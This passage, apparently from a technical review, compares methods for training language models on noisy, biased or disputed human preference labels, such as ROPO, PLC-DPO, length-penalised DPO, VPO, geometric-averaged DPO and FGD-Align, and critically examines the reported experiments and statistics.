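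Label smoothing did worse than no correction in both experiments. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same ranking in simulations with random flips, with every method's settings tuned on clean data. Label-smoothed DPO had a relative error 0.04 higher than ordinary DPO, and robust DPO had one 0.23 lower. Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to the reward model in RLHF on the film reviews, raising the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87.

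### Down-weighting and filtering suspicious pairs

Robust preference optimisation (ROPO), the method of Liang and colleagues, does not require a known flip rate. It alternates between training with a modified loss and replacing the pairs that look wrong. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)

with α = 14 in the main experiments. However badly a label conflicts with the policy, the second term cannot exceed α, so it has little pull on pairs that the policy firmly ranks the other way. When the rejected response leads by 3, ROPO gives the pair a weight of 0.39, compared with DPO's 0.95, and it reserves its largest weights for pairs in which the two responses are nearly level.

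Liang and colleagues prove that randomly flipping labels at a rate below 50% does not change the optimum of the second term, because this term completely favours the majority's response, whatever the size of the majority. A 60–40 split has the same optimum as a unanimous vote, so flips that turn 60–40 into 56–44 make no difference. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because its softer target might avoid discrimination against minorities.

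After each round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. For the prompt in each discarded pair, the policy generates new responses. ROPO pairs these with the original responses, labels the originals as better, and adds to the dataset the pair with the smallest loss.

Filtering by loss works only if wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones, and the DPO loss separates the two poorly. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response in each of two pairs, and the flip rate is 30%. A flipped label is then certain to have a larger loss than a correct one only if the policy's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. Among the 20% of training pairs with the largest losses, Liang and colleagues found that 60% had flipped labels under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

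The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The dialogue win rates are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the summary win rates are against the chosen summaries in the dataset.

| Model and task | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, dialogue | DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| | Label-smoothed DPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| | Robust DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
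| | ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| | Label-smoothed DPO | 52.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| | Robust DPO | 54.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Robust DPO's performance fell less than ordinary DPO's as the flip rate rose, but it started lower. On summaries, ROPO was 22 points ahead of DPO with no flipped labels. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels were noisy. The extra training pairs or some other effect of the new loss could also explain the gap.

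Liang and colleagues tested the parts of ROPO separately on the dialogue task. With 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new pairs lowered it slightly, to 87.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss, although Liang and colleagues describe filtering as the most effective part.

### Reversing suspicious labels: PLC-DPO

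A pair with a reversed label still contains useful information if the training method can tell that the label is wrong. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore try to correct such labels instead of discarding them. Their method, posterior label correction, treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or a tie. Each training step has five parts:

1. Compute the margin m of every pair in the batch, as in ordinary DPO.
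2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation. The result, z, is positive if the policy agrees with the label more than it usually does and negative if it agrees less.
3. Give each pair three scores: z/0.55 for clean, −z/0.55 for flipped and −|z|/1.15 for a tie, plus a constant for each state. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum to get three weights that add up to 1. The update treats these weights as fixed numbers, so that the policy cannot reduce its loss by changing them.
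4. Compute the loss for each state: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for a tie. The tie loss is lowest when the margin is zero. Average the three losses using the weights.
5. Mix this corrected loss with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss gets a larger share when one state clearly dominates, up to a maximum of 85%. For the first 7% of training, its share is zero.

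If the three constants are equal and a pair has z = −1, its weights are 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for a tie. At full strength, about 70% of the pair's training weight goes to the reversed label, 26% to the recorded label and the rest to the tie loss.

Because z measures a pair's margin relative to recent margins, a pair can look flipped even when the policy agrees with its label. For example, if recent margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1. A larger constant for the clean state makes this mistake less likely.

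Cho and colleagues trained on four datasets with up to three base models each and compared the results on up to seven sets of test prompts, giving 57 combinations in all. Each figure in the table is the average win rate, in per cent, against ordinary DPO trained on the same data, so 50 means no difference. Of the methods not yet described, RE-PO weights the recorded and reversed labels by an estimate of which is right, while Dr. DPO and γ-PO adjust how strongly the loss relies on each pair.

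| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

It is unclear which method the second row represents. "rDPO" usually stands for robust DPO, but Cho and colleagues credit it in their list of baselines to a different paper, on correcting for length. The 55.5 may therefore not be a result for robust DPO.

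The overall ranking also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. The second-place method beat ordinary DPO only on HH-Golden. ROPO came last overall but was within about a point of PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO. Its large gain on HH-Golden is hard to explain as error correction, because that dataset replaces the preferred responses with better ones and so should have few wrong labels.

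#### Tests with added flips and ties

For the flip tests, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and compared each method with ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. The table shows win rates (%) on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
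| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| "rDPO" | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points. PLC-DPO and ROPO did better with 20% flips than with 5%, probably by chance, and RE-PO's fall of 8 points could be chance too. Only the fall of more than 22 points for "rDPO" is too large to dismiss as chance.

With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO and ROPO did about equally well under heavy noise. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data in 72% of comparisons on Nectar and 70% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO beat it in 69% on both. The methods differed most on the original Nectar labels, where PLC-DPO won 50% of comparisons and ROPO only 26%. ROPO may have done badly there because it discards a fifth of the pairs whether or not their labels are wrong.

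For the tie tests, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58% with no added ties to 69% with 30% of pairs replaced. The win rate of RE-PO, which allows only the two preference directions, rose from 47% to 52%. In a separate test without added ties, removing PLC-DPO's tie state lowered its average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing its flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

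They also applied a trained model to the human labels of MultiPref, without further training. The average weight for a tie was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs where annotators diverged and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the differences are too small to help much in deciding whether a particular pair divides people.

#### Reasons for caution

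Most of these results come from single training runs, and the random seed can change the outcome. When Cho and colleagues compared DPO runs with three different seeds against one fixed DPO run, the average win rate on the Vicuna prompts was 41%, although the method was the same. In this check, PLC-DPO averaged 66% and ROPO 59%. On the UltraFeedback test prompts, ROPO did slightly better than PLC-DPO.

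The judge was a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, PLC-DPO's win rate on the Vicuna prompts fell from 77% to 61%, and its win rate on a sample of 200 prompts from another benchmark was almost the same as ROPO's. PLC-DPO therefore improved on ordinary DPO under both judges, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge.

A more basic concern is that PLC-DPO uses the policy's own margins to decide which labels are wrong. If the policy has learned a mistaken preference, PLC-DPO can reverse correct labels that conflict with that preference, and training on the reversed labels strengthens the mistake. Cho and colleagues delay the correction at the start of training to reduce this risk. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average weight for the flipped state was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, so the method detected many of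 the flips.

The results were less reassuring in another test, where Cho and colleagues corrupted pairs that they call hard. At a corruption rate of 5%, the flipped state had an average weight of 0.07 on the corrupted pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so the method treated the unchanged labels as more likely to be flipped. The corrupted pairs clearly got the higher weight only at a rate of 30%, with 0.55 against 0.43.

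They also checked the method against a reward model not used in training. On clean held-out pairs, the flipped state tended to have a higher weight where this reward model disagreed with the dataset's label. But the reward model belongs to the same Skywork series as the judge. If PLC-DPO moves labels towards that series' preferences, its win rates will rise whether or not people would agree with the changes.

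### Label bias and response length

Label bias pushes labels in one direction, so random flips do not imitate it. Suppose 45% of careful annotators would prefer the longer of two responses. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the longer response's vote share becomes 47%, and the shorter response still wins. If 20% of annotators instead pick the longer response without reading either, its share becomes 56%. At β = 0.1, training on the careful votes would multiply the longer response's odds by 0.13, whereas training on the biased votes would multiply them by 11. Recruiting more annotators with the same habit does not help, because the bias affects both majority votes and soft labels.

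Correcting for flipped labels may not help either. Once a policy has learned to favour longer responses, it will have low margins on correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter response won, and PLC-DPO could wrongly treat those labels as flips. Hostile annotators are even harder to handle because they can choose which labels to falsify. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) study this problem.

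*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO encourages long answers if the chosen responses are systematically longer than the rejected ones. The way DPO computes the margin adds to the problem. A response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 3 to the total for a 300-token response but only 1 for a 100-token response. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead.

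Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put a price on length. Their policy maximises the reward minus α for every token, along with the usual KL penalty. The derivation of DPO then leads to the loss

loss = −log σ( m + α(|a| − |b|) )

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose three of four annotators prefer a response that is 100 tokens longer than the other. Ordinary DPO has its best margin at 1.10. With α = 0.01, the length term accounts for 1 of this, so the policy needs a margin of only 0.10. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the best margin is 2.10.

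*BA-DPO* (2026) tests this method, under the name R-DPO, on the human labels of MultiPref. After ordinary DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave answers 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's, and one with 8 billion gave answers 68 tokens longer. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of this increase. However, on held-out pairs affected by length, the policy favoured the shorter response, so the correction had reversed the bias. The paper's own method, which learns the size of the correction during training, shortened the answers less. A method designed to protect groups of annotators from being outvoted changed neither the bias nor the length of the answers, because all the groups shared the same bias.

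Reward models show the same kind of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, scored them lower. Some of the newer models ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones.

Answer length can also distort evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of responses, one a padded version of the other. Three clearly favoured the padding, while Claude slightly disfavoured it. All five tended to prefer a complete answer to one cut short, but a judge that looked only at length would do the same. In BA-DPO's experiment with the larger model, the reward model used as judge ranked the training methods in exactly the order of their answer lengths, longest first. Ordinary DPO scored 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1, but these scores cannot show whether the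 shorter answers were worse.

With real annotators, there is also no correct length to aim for, since longer answers are sometimes better. BA-DPO points out that the token count measures how much a policy's answer length has changed, but not whether the new length is right.

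## Training experiments that compare ways of merging labels

To see what merging does when annotators really disagree, researchers can collect several labels for each item, merge them in different ways and train a model on each version. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with five merging rules in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*.

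The study had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 5,475 ratings per quality, or 27,375 in all. The ratings cover 1,761 pairs, each made up of one prompt and one response, with about three raters per pair. Raters of the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

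The researchers used gender-related keywords to select prompts, many of them hostile, from datasets on safety and bias. An uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B, wrote the responses. It answered some prompts without any added instruction and others with one, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

### How single ratings became preference pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. According to the paper's supplement, the response with the better rating was labelled chosen and the other rejected. The supplement does not explain how the researchers matched ratings from different people. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random, so only about 2% of participants would have rated two responses to the same prompt, even if all five versions of every prompt were in the pool. Nearly all the training pairs must therefore compare one person's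 rating of one response with another person's rating of the other. If a lenient participant rated response A and a strict one rated response B, A could be labelled chosen even though both people would have preferred B.

Suppose responses a and b each have three raters, and a rating of 5 means "strongly agree" that the response is toxic. Response a gets ratings of 1, 2 and 4, and b gets 2, 4 and 5. The table applies the five rules to these ratings, assuming that every remaining rating of a is compared with every remaining rating of b. The last column gives the change in toxicity after DPO training in the actual experiment.

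| Merging rule | Result in the example | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | Six rows with a chosen, one with b chosen, two ties | −0.242 |
| Averaged ratings, rounded to the nearest point | 2 against 4, so one row with a chosen | −0.229 |
| Majority vote (the most common rating, ties broken at random) | No rating is the most common, so one drawn at random for each response | −0.158 |
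| One rater at random | One rating drawn at random for each response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | No row | −0.039 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The changes are relative to the same models before training, pooled over seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were either uncensored or modified to remove their tendency to refuse, so their toxicity had plenty of room to fall.

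### Whether the disagreement itself helped

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. They conclude that disagreement between annotators is informative, and that majority vote and consensus filtering weaken alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

The amount of training data could explain part of this. Keeping every toxicity rating leaves 5,475, whereas averaging, majority vote and random selection each leave 1,761. If raters disagree on 85% of responses, full consensus leaves only about 260. A training pair needs two such responses to the same prompt, so if unanimity on one is independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2% of the possible pairs survive. The paper says that full consensus results in fewer examples but does not report how many training pairs each rule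 produced. Full consensus may therefore have performed poorly because it discards nearly all the data. *From Individual to Common* (2026) separated consensus preferences from individual ones in another dataset and found that the consensus preferences were the more data-efficient training signal.

Averaging did much better than majority vote, and data size cannot explain the difference because both rules leave one rating per response. Averaging achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating, although it removes every dissenting label before training. Giving every rating some influence on which response won was therefore enough for most of the benefit, even without showing the model that people disagreed.

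Majority vote was also at a disadvantage in this set-up. On a five-point scale, three raters can easily give three different answers, and two raters who disagree never produce a majority. Without a majority, the rule picks a rating at random, which probably explains why it did barely better than random selection. When three raters each choose between two responses, there is always a majority, so the result is weak evidence about majority votes on ordinary preference labels.

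The dissenting ratings seem to carry information, but perhaps only because three measurements are better than one. A better test of whether dissent has value of its own would use the same number of training pairs for every merging rule and have annotators compare the responses directly. It should also report the penalty coefficient, which the paper does not give.

The outcome measure is also narrow. Two human experts checked the judge on 50 responses and agreed with its scores for toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time on average. This agreement supports using the scores to measure toxicity, but the rules might rank differently on helpfulness or on prompts about other subjects. No rule was consistently better on a general-knowledge test. Full consensus lowered the largest model's accuracy from 56.9% to 51.4% but raised the smallest model's from 40.5% to 41.8%.

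### Rating scales, mixed qualities and demographic groups

In a second comparison, Ali and colleagues kept all the toxicity ratings but converted them to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Coarser scales create more ties, because "agree" and "strongly agree" become the same answer, and the two-point scale also drops every neutral rating. The coarser scales therefore probably left fewer usable pairs, which would weaken training even if the answers were equally informative. The paper reports almost the same p-value (0.014) for the five-point scale's lead over the two-point scale as for its much smaller lead over the three-point scale, so one of the p-values may be wrong.

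Mixing labels about different qualities weakened DPO's effect on toxicity. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when trained on toxicity pairs alone, but by only 0.159 when the dataset also contained pairs chosen for emotional awareness. The two goals can conflict, since participants called 21% of the emotionally aware responses toxic. Group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 on the same mixed data.

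Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote.

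The groups also rated the same material differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which the paper misreports as men rating responses 18% less toxic. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Such differences need not affect DPO, because a group that rates everything one point higher still puts the responses in the same order.

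The trained models can differ only if the groups ordered some responses differently or the random selection of ratings differed. The judge's scores then show which group's order was closer to the judge's. A higher score for models trained on liberals' ratings may mean that GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness similarly to liberal participants. It does not mean that conservatives would find those models more emotionally aware. Participants also disagreed within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

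### Three ways to use the size of a majority

Ali and colleagues changed the data but used the standard DPO loss throughout. Other researchers have changed the loss so that a close vote has a different effect from a clear one. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) uses the number of votes to estimate what a larger population would prefer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reduces the influence of pairs on which people disagree. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines graded verdicts on several criteria into one soft label. The table shows how a 3–1 vote for response a affects the policy under each method, with majority vote and the plain vote share for comparison.

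| Method | Training target for a | Best margin | Multiplier on the reference odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | None | No finite value |
| Vote share as soft label | 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,049 |
| VPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| FGD-Align, if all four preferences are clear | 0.83 | 1.60 | About 9 million |
| Geometric-averaged DPO | 1, with the margin halved | None | No finite value |

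VPO gives the fourth annotator's vote more weight than the plain vote share does, FGD-Align gives it less, and geometric-averaged DPO uses it only to make the policy change more slowly.

### Vote-based preference optimisation

A vote of 3–1 and a vote of 300–100 have the same vote share, but the first is much weaker evidence that most people prefer response a. Vote-based preference optimisation (VPO) accounts for this by using a standard Bayesian estimate of θ, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a.

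1. Before any votes, the method assumes that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which favours neither response. With c = 1, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. If v₁ people vote for a and v₂ for b, the probability of those votes is proportional to θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂.
3. Combining the two gives a Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c) distribution for θ.
4. The average of that distribution, which is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, becomes the soft label:

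target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The formula in effect adds c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, a 3–1 vote becomes 4–2, which gives a target of 0.667, while 300–100 becomes 301–101, which gives 0.749. At β = 0.1, the multiplier on the reference odds is 1,024 for the panel of 4 and about 55,000 for the panel of 400. A unanimous 4–0 vote gets a target of 0.83, so its best margin is finite, which it isn't under ordinary DPO. A pair with only one label gets 0.667, the same as the 3–1 vote.

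The same target also works with IPO, which trains the gap in log-ratios towards (target − 0.5)/β. For the 3–1 vote at β = 0.1, using this target lowers the multiplier from 12 to 5.3.

Cho, Park and Lee tested the method on Reddit votes and GPT-4 scores, not on panels of annotators. Their main dataset consists of Reddit comments, and they count a comment's votes as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. In one example, comments with scores of 101 and 9 count as a vote of 101 to 9 and get a target of 0.91, while scores of 15 and 14 give 0.52. But Reddit users can vote for both comments or for neither, rather than choosing between them, and a comment that more people see can collect more votes. For UltraFeedback, the researchers raised 2 to the power of GPT-4's score, so scores of 8 and 7 became 256 and 128 votes. The resulting soft label is based on the strength of one model's preference.

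The table gives win rates (%) against the starting model after training on the Reddit data, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9 | 32.7 |
| Label-smoothed DPO, assumed flip rate 0.1 | 51.6 | 35.0 |
| Label-smoothed DPO, assumed flip rate 0.3 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| DPO with VPO targets | 57.1 | 55.4 |
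| IPO | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| IPO with VPO targets | 56.5 | 51.7 |

With LLaMA 7B, ordinary DPO made the model much worse than before training. VPO avoided this, and its win rate was 23 points higher than ordinary DPO's. Label smoothing with the same fixed rate for every pair, which doesn't use votes, gave 19 of those 23 points. With Pythia, fixed smoothing hurt performance, and VPO was only about one point ahead of ordinary DPO. For IPO, the vote-based targets made almost no difference to these win rates.

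The choice of c raises further doubt about the small gains. Cho, Park and Lee tried five values with Pythia, and c = 1 did best on the same test prompts they used for the comparison in the table. With c = 0.3, the win rate fell from 57.1% to 49.1%. The two settings produce almost the same targets for comments with dozens of votes (0.916 and 0.911 for the example with 101 and 9), so the eight-point fall is surprising. Pairs with few votes or ordinary variation between training runs may have caused it.

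There is better evidence that the method shifts training toward the pairs with clear winners. In UltraFeedback, responses that won clearly were shorter on average than those that won narrowly, and the model trained by DPO with VPO targets wrote answers about half as long as the ordinary DPO model's. In the Reddit data, the clear winners were longer, and so were the trained model's answers. After UltraFeedback training, the method beat ordinary DPO by 57% to 54% on the general test prompts, but ordinary DPO led by 58% to 57% once the evaluation corrected for length. A later version of the paper, *VPO* (2026), applies the same estimate to reward models.

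### Geometric-averaged DPO

Geometric-averaged DPO starts from a different view of what a soft label is for. It replaces the policy's probability of a with π(a)^p × π(b)^(1−p), where p is the soft label for a, and its probability of b with π(a)^(1−p) × π(b)^p. The same replacement applies to the reference policy. When these mixtures enter the DPO margin, most of the exponents cancel and the loss becomes

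loss = −log σ( (2p − 1) × m )

Here a is the response with the larger share of the votes. A unanimous vote has a factor of 1, which gives ordinary DPO. An even split has a factor of 0, so the pair has no effect. A 3–1 vote has a factor of 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5m) and the pair behaves like a unanimous one with half the penalty coefficient.

At the start of training, the geometric loss has the same slope as the ordinary soft-label loss, −0.25 for a 3–1 vote. At a margin of 1.10, the slope of the soft-label loss reaches zero and the policy stops changing. The geometric loss still has a slope of −0.18 at that margin, and its slope stays negative however large the margin becomes, so the dissenting vote slows the policy's movement but doesn't set a point at which it stops.

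*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that geometric averaging is better suited to writing text than training a model to match the distribution of preferences in soft labels. A model that always writes its most likely answer uses only the peak of its distribution. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two peaks in the training data, training to match the soft labels put the policy's peak on actions with low rewards. Ordinary DPO and the geometric version moved more probability to actions with high rewards.

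The language model experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small model from Google. The soft labels came from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from people's votes. PaLM 2-L compared the two responses in each pair, and the soft label was the probability it gave to preferring the first, averaged over both orders of presentation. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, and the table shows how often (%) it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer it had written itself.

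| Dataset | DPO | Soft labels | Geometric-averaged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Everyday plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Everyday plans, with more low-confidence labels | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

The geometric version beat ordinary DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO on five of the six, and the gap was largest when few labels were confident. The paper calls the soft-label baseline conservative DPO, although its targets vary from pair to pair.

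Part of the adjustment comes from β, because multiplying the margin by 2p − 1 reduces the effective penalty coefficient. So the best β on the everyday plans was 0.3 for the geometric version and 0.1 for ordinary DPO. With β = 0.3, a 3–1 vote trains the policy as a single winner would with β = 0.15.

A probability from one model also differs from a vote, since 0.75 may mean only that PaLM 2-L is unsure which response is better. The paper leaves tests with human votes to future work.

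### FGD-Align

Pan and colleagues use the strength of each verdict as well as its direction. They borrow from fuzzy-set theory, in which something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each verdict into three numbers, for a low, middle and high estimate of the preference for a. "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6).
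2. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, find a central opinion that outliers cannot move far, and rank the annotators by how close they are to it.
3. Average the annotators' verdicts with weights that depend on this rank.
4. Average the criteria, with more weight for those on which annotators agree more.
5. Average the three numbers that remain, and use the result as the soft label in the DPO loss.

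With four annotators and the paper's settings, the weights in step 3 are about 7%, 42%, 42% and 7%. If three annotators clearly prefer a and one clearly prefers b, the dissenter ranks last and has a weight of 7%, compared with 25% in a plain average of the four verdicts. This raises the target for a from 0.70 to 0.83. The method therefore reduces the minority's influence in this case, although Pan and colleagues describe it as preserving minority preferences.

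The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on MultiPref and tested on 200 pairs where annotators agreed and 200 where they disagreed. The uncertainty score in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the model's predicted preference and 50%, calculated on the pairs where annotators disagreed. The separation score is the chance that the model is less certain about a random pair with disagreement than about a random pair with agreement.

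| Model | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Uncertainty score | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO on majority votes | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 92.5% with DPO to 96.5% with FGD-Align. The accuracy gain on MultiPref is large, but the uncertainty score is less impressive because the untrained model scored almost the same. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would get a perfect uncertainty score, while one that correctly predicted 75% on a 3–1 vote would lose marks.

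The separation scores here are higher than the near-chance scores that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found for reward models trained on the same data. Even the untrained model scores 0.726, so Pan and colleagues may have chosen test pairs that were easier to tell apart.

Another test compared merging rules under the ordinary DPO loss, with four large language models as annotators. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority vote, 78.5% to 81.5% with three other voting rules, including Borda count, and 85.5% with the winners that the fuzzy method selected. Using the method's soft labels instead of single winners raised accuracy to 90.0%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the test cannot distinguish between the four voting rules.

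Another of the paper's comparisons suggests that training runs vary by several points. Replacing the low, middle and high estimates for each verdict with the middle one alone lowered accuracy on MultiPref from 90.0% to 85.5%. But the paper always sets the low and high estimates 0.1 below and above the middle one. These differences cancel in the final average, so both versions should produce the same targets. The 4.5-point gap must come from something else, such as chance or a difference that the paper does not describe.

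### Benchmark scores and fidelity to the annotators

In each of these four studies, at least one method that used more of the ratings did better than DPO on a single winner chosen by majority or by a threshold. Soft labels helped in the studies by Cho, Park and Lee and by Pan and colleagues, but they usually made the model's writing worse in the experiments with PaLM 2.

Part of this conflict comes from what the studies measured. Pan and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could predict annotators' choices. The PaLM 2 experiments included a similar test, and soft labels again did best on average. Ordinary DPO predicted the labels with 94% accuracy on pairs from the same source as the training data, but its accuracy fell to 62% when one of the responses came from GPT-4. The soft-label model predicted the labels most accurately, but on the same planning task its answers did worst with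 the judge.

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers a policy's answers, regardless of what the annotators wanted. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, less toxicity always counts as better. If a third of the participants found a blunt answer acceptable, a policy that sometimes gave blunt answers would represent the participants more faithfully but score worse. Training on GPT-4o-mini's own toxicity scores, without the participants' labels, might well have produced a higher win rate than any of the five merging rules.

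The evaluations also hide minority responses. The temperature was zero in Ali and colleagues' evaluations and in the PaLM 2 experiments, so the model always chose the most probable next token. At that setting, a policy that would write the minority's answer 40% of the time when sampling from its full distribution could produce the same text as one that would never write it. Pan and colleagues measured variety on prompts that divided annotators. The share of two-word sequences that were unique was 29% before training, 23% after DPO and 44% after FGD-Align. More varied wording may accommodate different preferences, but it does not show that the answers vary in the ways annotators wanted.

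To test fidelity directly, researchers could take pairs with many human votes, hold some of them out of training and compare the vote shares with the policy's predicted preferences, σ(m). A rough version would be possible with the Community Alignment dataset, which has prompts with at least ten annotators each. Researchers would also have to sample responses from the policy, because at a low β a policy can predict a split vote exactly and still almost never write the minority's response.

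## Training methods that keep track of who gave each label

In the earlier example of reliability weighting, the developer knew that two annotators gave the correct label 60% of the time and the third 90%. Developers rarely have such figures. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate them from the labels alone, and recent methods build the same idea into DPO. Other methods are based on the assumption that annotators want different things, and use the record of who gave each label to try to prevent the majority's preferences from deciding every answer.

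### Estimating reliability from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It alternates between guessing the true labels and checking the annotators against those guesses:

1. Start with a guess at each true label, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, work out how often they gave each label when the true label was probably "a", "b" or "tie". These rates form the annotator's confusion matrix.
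3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label. In the earlier example, this is the step that gave response a a 20% chance of being better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

This is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM). Each round fits the labels at least as well as the last, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best. A confusion matrix records an annotator's habits as well as their accuracy. For example, an annotator who avoids taking sides has a high rate of ties whatever the true label is.

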